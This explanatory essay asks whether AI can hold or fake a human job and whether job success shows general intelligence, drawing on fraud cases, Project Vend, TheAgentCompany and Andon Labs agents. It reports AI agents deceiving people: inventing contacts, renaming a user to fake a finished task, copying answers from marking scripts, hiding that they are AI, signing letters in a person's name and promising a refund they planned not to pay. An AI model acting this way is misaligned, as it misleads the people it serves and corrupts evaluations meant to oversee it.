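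The operators also did some of the work. They decided what to ask, described the task, supplied pictures of the page they were building and passed the results to the employer. This resembles the copying and pasting in the research on the AI floor, except that here it apparently worked in real jobs. Nobody tested whether Claude could have kept the same jobs without a person relaying messages.

Success is also weaker evidence of ability when an AI secretly helps a person. An employer who receives good code can be much less confident than before that the worker is a skilled programmer.

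Investigators have noticed a similar problem outside hiring. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that a sophisticated cyberattack is no longer a reliable sign of a sophisticated attacker. In another of its cases, somebody who didn't speak Arabic used Claude to run a covert recruitment campaign in Syrian dialect and translate the replies as they arrived. Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are poor evidence of how common such misuse is.

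### People who supply only the identity

People can divide a job in this way without AI. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes an infiltration of a North Korean group that had recruited a woman called Jasmine for her spoken English. She had no technical skills and had never been to an interview. Within days, the group gave her an invented persona and an interview with a client's chief executive. Her role was to attend interviews and client meetings while others in the group did the technical work.

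A client who met Jasmine and later received good code would naturally credit her with it. The client would make the same mistake if Claude, rather than a hidden colleague, had written the code. The code would then be evidence of Claude's ability instead of the colleague's, but the interview would be no better at revealing who wrote it. McKenzie reports that Jasmine's presence caused the group many difficulties.

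Other people supply introductions and cover. McKenzie believes that an American staffing agency was a front for the group and that its chief executive placed the workers with clients. In October 2026, the US Department of Justice charged 14 people with helping North Korean workers get jobs at American companies by fraud. Reddy (2026) reports in *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* that investigators also made two arrests and seized 187 computer devices. No court has yet tested these accusations, but they suggest that the schemes still needed a lot of human help long after AI could write the code.

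Security companies report a similar mixture of human and AI help. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security firm Nisos infiltrated a group that used AI in interviews but also depended on equipment in the United States. In September 2026, another firm, Huntress, said that North Korean applicants had moved beyond technology jobs into healthcare, sales and marketing, according to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*. Applying for a wider range of jobs doesn't show that the applicants can do them well. Both firms also sell protection against such threats, so the criminal charges, brought by prosecutors with no such commercial interest, are better evidence that the problem is real.

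### An AI agent in a hiring contest

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf. Entrants had to train the best language model they could in ten minutes on eight powerful chips, and the model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reported that top performers might get job interviews and that OpenAI planned to hire a small group of junior researchers in June. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* confirms that finding talent was one of the goals. The contest was therefore partly a work sample judged by a prospective employer.

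The company Weco entered an AI agent called Aiden. Weco's chief executive, Zhengyao Jiang, said in his conference talk *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (2026) that about 1,000 people made 2,000 submissions, of which OpenAI accepted 47 as records. Aiden set seven of those records, and the most successful human set three. Jiang called Aiden "the one candidate they couldn't hire".

OpenAI reproduced all the records, so they don't depend on Weco's word. Reproducing them also meant that the entrant's identity could not affect the score, because the same code would train an equally good model whoever wrote it.

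It is harder to confirm that Aiden did the work. OpenAI's article praises one of the seven records but credits it to a user called dexhunter and never mentions Aiden. Dexhunter is the Weco engineer who built the agent. On GitHub, the website where entrants submitted their code, he explains that "Aiden files under my account", but also describes the seven entries as "mine" and gives the total number of records as 46. Aiden had no identity of its own to enter with, so it used dexhunter's.

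The rules may explain this, because OpenAI required participants to be at least 18 and legal residents of a supported country, conditions that an adult engineer can meet but an AI cannot. The terms also rejected submissions "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means". Read literally, this might have excluded Aiden's entries and many others, since most entrants mentioned using AI agents. OpenAI evidently didn't read it that way, because it accepted the records and praised agents for making the contest easier to enter. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in praising them.

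Finishing first on the leaderboard did not entitle anyone to a job. Under the terms, the leaderboard was "for entertainment purposes only" and any opportunities were at OpenAI's discretion. Jiang was commenting on Aiden's status, and he does not say that OpenAI considered the agent and turned it down.

### How much of the ability was Aiden's?

Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments in 22 days. Jiang says that 28% of Aiden's submissions became records and that other entrants built on its work more than on anyone else's. But almost all of the ideas behind its records came from people, through research papers or public discussions. Aiden sometimes implemented an idea that a researcher had abandoned as too difficult to implement.

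The contest scored models by how many bits they needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so a lower score was better. For one record, Aiden started at 1.0719. It added gated attention, a technique from a research paper, which improved the score to 1.0680 but made the model too large to qualify. Compressing the model to fit the limit brought the score back up to 1.0718. Later, another entrant published a better way of dividing text into units. Aiden combined this with its earlier changes and reached 1.0655 after about five days of work.

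Compressing the model was a sensible response to a problem that Aiden's own change had created, and much of a junior researcher's work is making other people's ideas run. Inventing ideas is a different skill, which OpenAI wanted to find. Runpod, which sponsored the contest, quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying it should test whether candidates could "come up with creative ideas in a sandbox setting". Jiang credits Aiden with only a very small share of original ideas, which is believable because Jiang had a reason to claim more.

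An entrant could set the most records without winning, because a submission counted as a record if it was the best at the time. Someone who published many small improvements could therefore collect more records than someone who waited and published a large one. A user called codemath3000 finished with the best score, 1.0565, while Aiden's best was 1.0645.

Weco has a commercial interest in the story. Its sign-up form offers early access to Aiden as an "autonomous ML engineer" that will work alongside a customer's own team. Customers can get Aiden's work without hiring it, so its lack of paperwork need not matter to them.

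### An AI recruiter that did not pretend to be human

The best-controlled evidence about an AI doing part of a real job comes from a field experiment on recruitment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran it with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for 48 postings (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). After an initial screening, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, to PSG's voice agent Anna AI, or to a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

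Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be working there after 30 days than those interviewed by humans. These are relative differences, so if 100 applicants interviewed by humans got offers, about 112 would in an equally large group interviewed by the AI. Most of the professional recruiters surveyed had expected the AI to do no better than humans, and about 60% had expected its interviews to be worse.

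More offers alone would not prove that the interviews were better, since the AI might have made weak candidates look good. If so, more new employees would probably have left early or struggled in the job. The retention figures are evidence against this, although they cover only 30 days. Jabarian thinks the AI got applicants to give clearer and more relevant answers, which helped the recruiters judge them.

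Applicants who could choose their interviewer knew that one option was an AI, and about 80% of them picked it. Those whom the researchers assigned to the AI probably knew too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, lists applicants' refusals among the experiment's limits, and people could hardly refuse an AI interviewer without knowing what it was. Applicants also rated the AI as significantly less natural than a human, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Anna AI therefore did this part of the job well without passing as human.

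Interviewing was only part of the job, however. Humans still evaluated candidates and decided whom to hire, and eWeek reports that they needed about twice as long to review the AI's interview notes. Technical faults disrupted roughly 7% of the AI interviews. The review adds that the evidence comes from a single recruitment firm and mostly from entry-level service jobs. PSG would benefit from good publicity for its product, but random assignment makes the comparison much harder to bias than a company's account of its own success.

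An AI interviewer isn't necessarily better at noticing an impostor. A different AI system conducted Jackie Morris's first interview, with the marketing company, and let her through to the next round.

### Who supplied what

The cases fit into a two-by-two table, if "identity" means whatever the employer or contest organiser accepted as the worker's own.

| | People supplied the ability | AI supplied much of the ability |
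|---|---|---|
| People supplied the identity | Ordinary employees; Jasmine, whose colleagues did the technical work | North Korean operators using Claude; Aiden, on its engineer's account |
| AI supplied the identity | Jake Moore, in interviews only | None of these cases |

Anna AI is not in the table because it worked openly and nobody had to supply a human identity for it. The boxes in the table also overlap somewhat. For example, Claude helped the North Korean operators invent their careers, and Moore had a program suggesting answers.

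Still, the cases show that identity and ability can each be present without the other, since one sound example of each is enough to prove it. Jasmine was acceptable as a candidate but could not do the technical work. Aiden could do work that OpenAI judged record-breaking but could not have entered the contest in its own right. Whether such work amounts to general intelligence is a separate question.

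The cases can't show how often impostors succeed, because they leave out impostors who have neither been caught nor confessed, and most of those whom employers rejected at the first interview.

They also don't show what AI can do alone. To divide the credit, an examiner would need to see the same work done by the person alone, by the AI alone and by the two together. If an operator alone reconciled 20% of a firm's invoices correctly, the AI alone 85%, and the two together 95%, the AI would deserve most of the credit. If the AI alone managed only 40%, the two together would be doing something that neither could do separately. Anthropic's evidence comes entirely from people and Claude working together, so Anthropic has to infer what the people could have done alone.

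The empty box would hold an AI that maintained its own human identity and also did the work. Octavius Fabrius applied for jobs itself and reportedly found a paid role, but it doesn't belong there because it was open about being an AI.

AI has already done most of the separate tasks involved in passing as an employee. An AI-generated face and voice have got through a job interview, and AI has interviewed people by voice and written code that satisfied employers. But in the fraud cases, people chose the jobs, obtained the documents, connected the tools and dealt with whatever went wrong. An AI would have to do these things too, or at least those that don't depend on somebody else's papers, before its success could count as its own.

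The lack of a known example is only weak evidence that no AI has ever passed completely as a human employee. One that did would look like an ordinary employee, so nobody would report it until somebody found out.

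## Do months of correspondence with colleagues require general abilities?

Writing to the same colleagues for months seems to require some general abilities, especially judgement about people. It also takes a lot of memory, which the software around an AI can partly supply.

The North Korean operators could read Claude's messages before sending them. An AI that held the bookkeeping job alone would have no one to check its messages. It would also have to get the sales manager to explain things that are not in any ledger, such as why a customer is refusing to pay.

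### One week of messages

People who call communication a formality are right about some of it, since a bookkeeper can send payment reminders from a template. But an ordinary week also makes demands like these:

1. Remembering commitments. On Monday the bookkeeper promises the owner a summary of travel costs by Thursday, and nobody mentions it again.
2. Keeping one consistent account of oneself. On Tuesday a colleague asks about the bad knee that the bookkeeper complained of last month.
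3. Working out what each colleague knows and wants. The warehouse manager asks whether the firm has paid for some pallets. She wants to know if they will arrive, so a payment reference is no use to her.
4. Noticing what was left unsaid. The owner asks for a cash forecast that leaves out the firm's biggest customer, and doesn't say why.
5. Judging when to write and when to wait. A customer has promised to pay on Friday. A reminder on Wednesday would annoy them, but waiting another fortnight might leave the firm short of money for wages.
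6. Repairing mistakes. The bookkeeper has paid an invoice twice, and has to tell the owner and get the money back.

A calendar could handle the travel costs. The late payment is harder for a simple program, because the right message depends on the rest of the correspondence. The customer may have broken their last two promises to pay, or the owner may have phoned them that morning. A program that sent a reminder every three days would ignore all this. Programmers could add exceptions, but there are far too many possible histories to list, as with Block's lookup table.

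These demands aren't peculiar to bookkeeping either. A paralegal or a project manager faces nearly all of them.

Repairing mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. Suppose an AI makes five promises a week, or 130 in six months, and forgets one in 50. Its chance of keeping them all is 0.98^130, or about 7%. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten lapses, its chance of leaving none unrepaired is 0.998^130, or about 77%. An AI with an imperfect memory could therefore keep the job if it was good at noticing and repairing its lapses.

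*If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, a later essay on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, derives a similar list from the task of planning a child's summer activities. The planner has to decide what to ask each family, when to follow up and which assumptions to check, while replies arrive at different times. The essay draws on a discussion among AI researchers, economists and founders, who broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers to AI that exceeds human abilities.

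### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to manage, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff filled the fridge and acted as the wholesalers. Claudius kept notes because a full history of the shop would not have fitted in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

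The customers knew Claudius was an AI, so it only had to do the job. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell anything dangerous, but it lost money. Some of its worst failures were in its correspondence. An employee questioned giving a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced it would abolish discount codes, but went back to offering them within days. For a time it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. When somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold for $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

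On 31 March, Claudius reported discussing restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, and threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting where security told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never happened, but afterwards Claudius stopped claiming to be a person.

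This started as a failure of memory, when Claudius recalled a conversation that never took place, and became a failure to keep a consistent account of itself. Claudius probably wasn't lying deliberately, because it had nothing to gain from promising a delivery that anyone waiting by the fridge could see hadn't happened. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, but mentions that the set-up included telling Claudius it was using email when it was actually using Slack.

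For six months, an AI posing as a human bookkeeper would have to imply that it had a body without promising anything that required one. An offer to drop off receipts in person, for example, could expose it.

For the next phase, the companies switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), they also added tools, including a customer database, reminders, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. They made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes, and compares such procedures to the institutional memory that keeps employees from repeating old mistakes. Loss-making weeks became rare, but the model and the tools changed during the same period, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

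Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents were also poor at judging when to stop writing, and sometimes messaged each other all night about "eternal transcendence". Both used the same model, and Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

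Claudius remained gullible. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee said that an entire part of the organisation had backed one suggestion. Claudius believed this without evidence, then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a security job at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to do so and the wage was below the legal minimum. A customer database doesn't help much here, because the difficulty is working out why somebody is making a claim.

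In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, explain another change. Claudius had been jumping between as many as ten conversations, so they split it into parallel branches that shared some memory. Each branch could concentrate on one conversation, while customers still felt they were writing to a single agent. Keeping a consistent account of oneself is therefore partly an engineering problem.

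Doing many things at once was still a problem for AI agents in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes an Andon agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference while about 25 journalists tried to break it. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which Claudius might well have believed. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and rushed to order everything the night before. Petersson said it was really good at a single task but became overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

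### TheAgentCompany

The shops are hard to compare because every customer asked for something different. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, gave agents the same 175 tasks in an imaginary software company. The company has a code repository, shared documents, a task tracker and a chat system. Its employees are characters played by another language model, each with a name, a role and responsibilities. In one finance task, the agent has to find the right finance director and settle some ambiguous questions before it can finish.

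Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 12 models that Xu and colleagues tested, completing 30.3% of the tasks. The next two completed 26.3% and 24.0%. Agents did better at programming than at administration and finance, although most people would find programming harder. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because developers had concentrated on coding, and because companies keep most administrative and financial work private, so models had seen little of it in training.

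Most models also struggled with tasks that used the chat system. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi on the frontend team, but the agent treated the task as finished without contacting her. A new employee would have understood that they should write to her. Another agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to question, so it renamed a different user with that person's name, which would have deceived a manager too. Xu and colleagues call this "deceiving oneself".

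*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, September 2026) reports newer results on 174 of the tasks, using two models that their makers have since improved on. In one setup, the agent had a fixed menu of 60 tools, such as "send a direct message" or "read a spreadsheet". In another, it had a command line, on which it could write and run its own programs.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
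|---|---|---|
| Menu of tools | 24.1% | 25.3% |
| Programs restricted to the menu | 29.9% | 24.1% |
| Command line | 50.6% | 47.7% |
| Command line and menu | 50.0% | 47.7% |
| Command line and reusable tools that the agent wrote | 47.7% | 45.4% |

Each percentage is the share of tasks that the model fully completed. The rise from 30% to 51% since the earlier tests is only a rough measure of progress, because Mak et al. used a different model to play the colleagues and fixed some faults, such as simulated colleagues missing messages.

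While developing the experiment, Mak and colleagues found that agents with a command line sometimes read the files behind the simulated colleagues instead of writing to them. Others copied answers from the marking scripts. The researchers encrypted the files and blocked access to the scripts. An agent that finds what it needs in a file has shown some ingenuity, but it has avoided the part of the task that tests communication. In a real company, a sales manager's reasons for giving a customer more time usually aren't in a file, so an agent would have to ask.

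Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about months of correspondence. A task took about three minutes on average with the command line. The researchers also reset the colleagues' memory between tasks, so if an agent was rude or broke a promise in one task, the colleagues would not remember it in the next.

### Agents writing to strangers

Some agents in 2026 had to deal with people who could remember, get annoyed or lie. Andon Labs gave one of them, Bengt, email, a phone number, a camera, internet access and money to spend. When asked to get a gym assembled in the office, Bengt found a worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched him through the camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left a good review. It didn't tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching. He had guessed that it was an AI from how it sounded on the phone, and had no complaints. Bengt therefore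 managed the job and the worker quite well without passing as human, and its main failure was that it wasn't honest with him.

*Man Lets AI Rent His Body* (Wilkins) retells how Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, accepted $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic through RentAHuman, a website on which AI agents hire people. Rogers discovered that the errand was a publicity stunt for an AI start-up and ignored a message about it that evening. By the next day the agent had sent ten more, sometimes only half an hour apart, to ask whether the flowers had arrived. Then it started writing to Rogers's work email. This was poor social judgement, unless somebody had set the messages to go out on a timer, in which case it shows what happens when a fixed rule replaces judgement.

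Hannah Fry's agent Cass had trouble buying paperclips and more trouble dealing with people. *Human Resources Director* reports that when Fry's team asked it to report a pothole, it sent a complaint, then wrote to Fry's member of parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. Later the team threatened to erase its memory unless its online mug shop made a sale by 9 a.m. Cass sent many messages and posts, including a pitch to the Science Museum, but sold nothing.

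The team then added an engineer called George to a group chat and told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George was Fry using another phone number. He said that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it. Cass gave him its passwords and posted them on a public website. The instruction was clear, and George was a stranger with an obvious reason to want Cass to break it, so this looks like a failure to work out what George wanted rather than a failure of memory.

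The clearest example of dishonesty comes from a simulation, Andon's Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Petersson and Backlund told Latent Space that a customer asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a refund on a faulty product. In its written reasoning, the model considered honesty, then concluded that it could skip the refund because every dollar mattered. It told the customer that it would pay the refund but never did.

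| Agent | Model | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Brought back discounts after promising to end them | Memory, or eagerness to please |
| Claudius, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Invented Sarah, then claimed to be a person | Memory; probably not a deliberate lie |
| Claudius, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0 or 4.5 | Believed an unsupported claim about votes | Social judgement |
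| Vendo | Not named | Recorded purchases that it hadn't made | Memory |
| Agent in TheAgentCompany | Not named | Didn't contact Chen Xinyi | Social judgement |
| Agent in TheAgentCompany | Not named | Renamed a user to get round a task | Honesty |
| Bengt | Not named | Didn't say that it was an AI or that it was watching | Honesty |
| RentAHuman agent | Not named | Sent ten reminders | Social judgement |
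| Cass | Not named | Signed a letter as Fry | Honesty |
| Cass | Not named | Gave its passwords to a stranger | Social judgement |
| Vending-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | Promised a refund that it had decided not to pay | Honesty |

The table can't show how common such failures are, because people rarely write articles about agents that handle routine correspondence without trouble. Several of the agents were also dealing with people who were trying to make them fail, and most bookkeepers' colleagues don't do that.

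Failures of honesty are also weaker evidence of a lack of ability than the other failures. To put off the customer, Opus 4.6 had to understand what the customer wanted to hear and weigh the risk of bad reviews. A bookkeeper that did this to suppliers might keep the job for quite a while, until one of them called the owner. The lie had no consequences in Vending-Bench. *CEO-Bench* (2026), a simulation of a whole company, is more realistic in this respect because mistakes later lead to lost customers and a damaged reputation.

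### The case for crediting the software

Sceptics can accept that correspondence is difficult and still deny that an AI needs general intelligence to manage it. They credit much of the AI's performance to scaffolding, the software around the model. A database can store the AI's promises, a template can set the tone, and a checklist can catch mistakes. Working remotely also makes it easier to pass as human, since nobody sees the bookkeeper's face and a two-hour wait for a reply seems normal.

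Project Vend gives this some support, because a reminder tool and a compulsory price check seem to have helped Claudius more than its manager did. *TheAgentCompany* directly compares two software frameworks running the same model. GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks under one and 4.0% under the other, which divided the work among several agents and kept losing track of its progress.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tested software that tracks progress on long tasks. With it, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 12 of 34 computer tasks (35.3%) instead of 7 (20.6%). Qwen 3.7-Plus, a weaker model, went from 2.8% to 8.3% on a different selection of tasks from the same benchmark. The software helped both models, but the weaker one still failed more than 90% of its tasks.

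Mak and colleagues doubled the score of an unchanged model by giving it fewer ready-made tools and letting it write whatever program the task needed. Adding the menu of 60 tools back made no detectable difference. The menu on its own seems to have been an irrelevant difficulty that hid ability the model already had, so the doubled score is probably not the strong evidence for the sceptics that it first appears to be.

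The longest tests also suggest that models themselves have improved. Andon runs every model on Vending-Bench with the same simple software, because it wants to test the model. Backlund says that early models broke down partway through the simulated year, and that current ones always reach the end. Andon also improved the software between the two versions of the test, so better models don't account for all of the improvement. Petersson thinks current models still do much worse than a competent person would.

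It is still fair to give an AI a calendar, since human bookkeepers have them too, but the source of the help matters. Claudius's checklist came from people who had watched it fail at that job, which is similar to having an owner quietly correct the AI's mistakes. An AI that noticed it was forgetting promises and started keeping a list would deserve credit for the list. Andon's founders have tried letting models design their own tools for a business like the vending machine. Backlund found that the models built elaborate systems they didn't need, instead of starting with something simple and improving it. In the experiment by Mak and colleagues, the tools that agents wrote for themselves didn't raise their scores either.

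Notes also have to be accurate. Vendo had somewhere to record its purchases, but it recorded some that it hadn't made. Software can store a promise for six months, but that won't help if the AI writes down the wrong promise or doesn't recognise that "leave it with me" was one.

Colleagues can also be part of the scaffolding. Andon opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, and Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of the first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The café kept operating, and the baristas put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

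The bookkeeper's colleagues might be just as patient, and the AI doesn't have to remember anything they remind it of. An examiner could allow for this by counting the reminders. If the AI kept 120 of its 130 promises, but 60 of those only after somebody asked, its colleagues did much of the remembering. The same count for a human bookkeeper in the same office would show whether that was unusual.

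## Does success in a job show general intelligence or only competence at that job?

An AI that kept the bookkeeping job for six months under its own name, without anyone quietly correcting its work, would have proved it could do bookkeeping. Whether this would be evidence that it could do other work depends on what people mean by intelligence and on how the AI became good at the job.

### Three definitions of intelligence

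Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence is, at bottom, how well an agent can achieve goals across many different environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- E is the set of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward can't exceed 1.
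- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.

If an AI accountant can do nothing but accounts, its score will be very low. Legg and Hutter conclude the same about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, because it does well in one complicated environment, which has a tiny weight, and badly nearly everywhere else. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, since that program can learn a little in a huge number of environments. But if the accountant has never tried anything else, nobody can know its score without finding out how it would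 do elsewhere. Even then they could only estimate it, because no computer program can calculate K for every environment.

The weights can also be criticized. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score. That is about as much information as 12 typed characters, so excellence in anything as complicated as an accounts department would hardly count. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, so the right choice of computer can make a single environment determine nearly the whole score. If the shortest program on the chosen computer described bookkeeping, the accountant would get a very high intelligence score. Restricting the choice to very simple computers would make it harder to manipulate the score in this way.

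In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks they didn't know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. An examiner therefore has to account for what the developers built in, how much practice the system had, and how different the final test was from anything it had met before.

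Suppose two AI bookkeepers make equally few mistakes. One trained on ten million ledgers from similar firms, while the other read a textbook and watched the previous bookkeeper for a week. The second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, but the employer couldn't tell which was which from six months of perfect ledgers.

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation, meaning how far a system can go beyond what it has met before. A bookkeeping AI that can read a new invoice from a familiar supplier shows local generalisation. One that copes with a new tax law, a change of software and a suspected fraud, without anyone reprogramming it, shows broad generalisation. If the firm moved it to the sales team and it learned that job too, it would show something closer to extreme generalisation, which is what Chollet means by general intelligence. The situation also has to be new to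 the developers. If they had foreseen the tax law and prepared the AI for it, they would deserve some of the credit.

Economic definitions are simpler, because they depend only on how much paid work an AI can do. Nilsson counted jobs, and Mann would weight them by pay. An AI that can do only accounting would score one of Nilsson's roughly 1,500 jobs, or about 0.07%, however it learned accounting. McPherson (2021) observes in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* that Nilsson's test side-steps the question of what general intelligence is. The test may still suit someone who wants to forecast wages.

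| Definition | An AI that can do only accounts | An AI that nobody has tried on anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Very low intelligence | Unknown; depends on how it would do in other environments |
| Chollet | Low intelligence across a wide range of tasks | Unknown; depends on how much training it needed and how fast it learns something new |
| Economic | As general as accounting's share of paid work | At least that share |

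Success in one job can be evidence of general intelligence, but it isn't enough to establish it under any of these definitions. People disagree about how strong that evidence is.

### Chess and other false alarms

Chess is the usual reason to doubt that success in a job shows general intelligence. According to Chollet, the computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involved planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and researchers assumed that a machine would need these abilities to play well. People do use them, but the chess computer Deep Blue instead searched through enormous numbers of possible moves, and its builders learned little that they could apply beyond similar board games.

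Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing how to play. A human champion must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. Deep Blue's programmers supplied much of its skill directly, so Chollet credits the intelligence to them. Legg and Hutter note that Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, would still be formidable if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

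A program that learns from data can be narrow too. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. An AI trained on millions of ledgers might likewise keep excellent books but fail when a dishonest supplier tried something unusual.

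Some people think critics use this argument to change the standard whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that each time a computer learned to do something clever, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that the critics are often right, because no single skill demonstrates intelligence in a machine. He thinks only the ability to learn new skills across a broad range would do so. His answer would be fairer if critics said in advance which range would satisfy them.

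McPherson makes a similar point about other researchers' proposals to test an AI by asking it to make coffee or understand a story. McPherson accepts that success would indicate intelligence, "but not necessarily general intelligence", because a general system must adapt to situations that nobody foresaw, and one task can't show whether it would. This argument is less convincing for a job than for making coffee, because a job includes many tasks, some of them unforeseen.

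Ng tried to deal with this problem by keeping the job secret until his test begins. A reader on the forum of DeepLearning.AI, which publishes Ng's newsletter *The Batch*, doubted that this was enough. The reader argued that a judge has to build the job out of familiar software, language and procedures, or nobody could evaluate the result. Language models are trained on many examples of these, so an AI might succeed by recombining patterns from its training instead of learning on the spot. The reader thought recombining patterns this way would still be a very valuable ability.

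But human trainees also recombine what they know. Someone starting at a call centre has used a telephone and has probably been an angry customer. The further the new job is from anything in the AI's training, the better success shows that it can learn. Success with a refund policy that resembled thousands of others would mean little, but it would be better evidence if the judge had invented a policy with strange rules and the AI mastered it after one explanation.

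### Why a job is harder to fake than a game

Chess has fixed rules, but a bookkeeper's work depends on what other people do. A supplier may go bankrupt, the owner may buy a firm with a different accounting system, or the tax office may question last year's return. Programmers can prepare an AI for some of these events but probably not for all of them.

A long job can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in results. Suppose one serious surprise comes up each week, and the AI loses the job if it handles one badly. In any one week, the employer could hardly distinguish an AI that handles 99% of surprises well from one that handles 96.5% well. But the first has about a 77% chance (0.99²⁶) of lasting six months, while the second has about a 40% chance.

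Different jobs also seem to need many of the same abilities. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues surveyed 410 employees in six areas of work, from warehouses to data analysis. For nearly every activity, the employees gave the most weight to planning, language, and memory for facts, procedures and the task in hand. Jobs differed mostly in what else they needed, such as empathy in sales and spatial reasoning in warehouses. If a bookkeeping AI has the shared abilities, it already has much of what an administrator needs.

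But the employees were describing what the work demands of people, and an AI may do it differently. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning while AI systems often succeed by statistical pattern matching. An AI could therefore do a job that people need to plan for, and still be unable to plan a warehouse move.

### One job compared with five

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI has general intelligence, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a generally intelligent AI has an 80% chance of succeeding in a job and a narrowly competent one has a 40% chance, roughly as in the example of the weekly surprises. The likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 40% = 2, so one success raises the odds to 2 to 9, and the observer should then be about 18% confident that the AI has general intelligence.

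Each further success doubles the odds again, provided that the jobs are unrelated and that neither the AI nor its makers had seen them before:

| Jobs done successfully | Odds of general intelligence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

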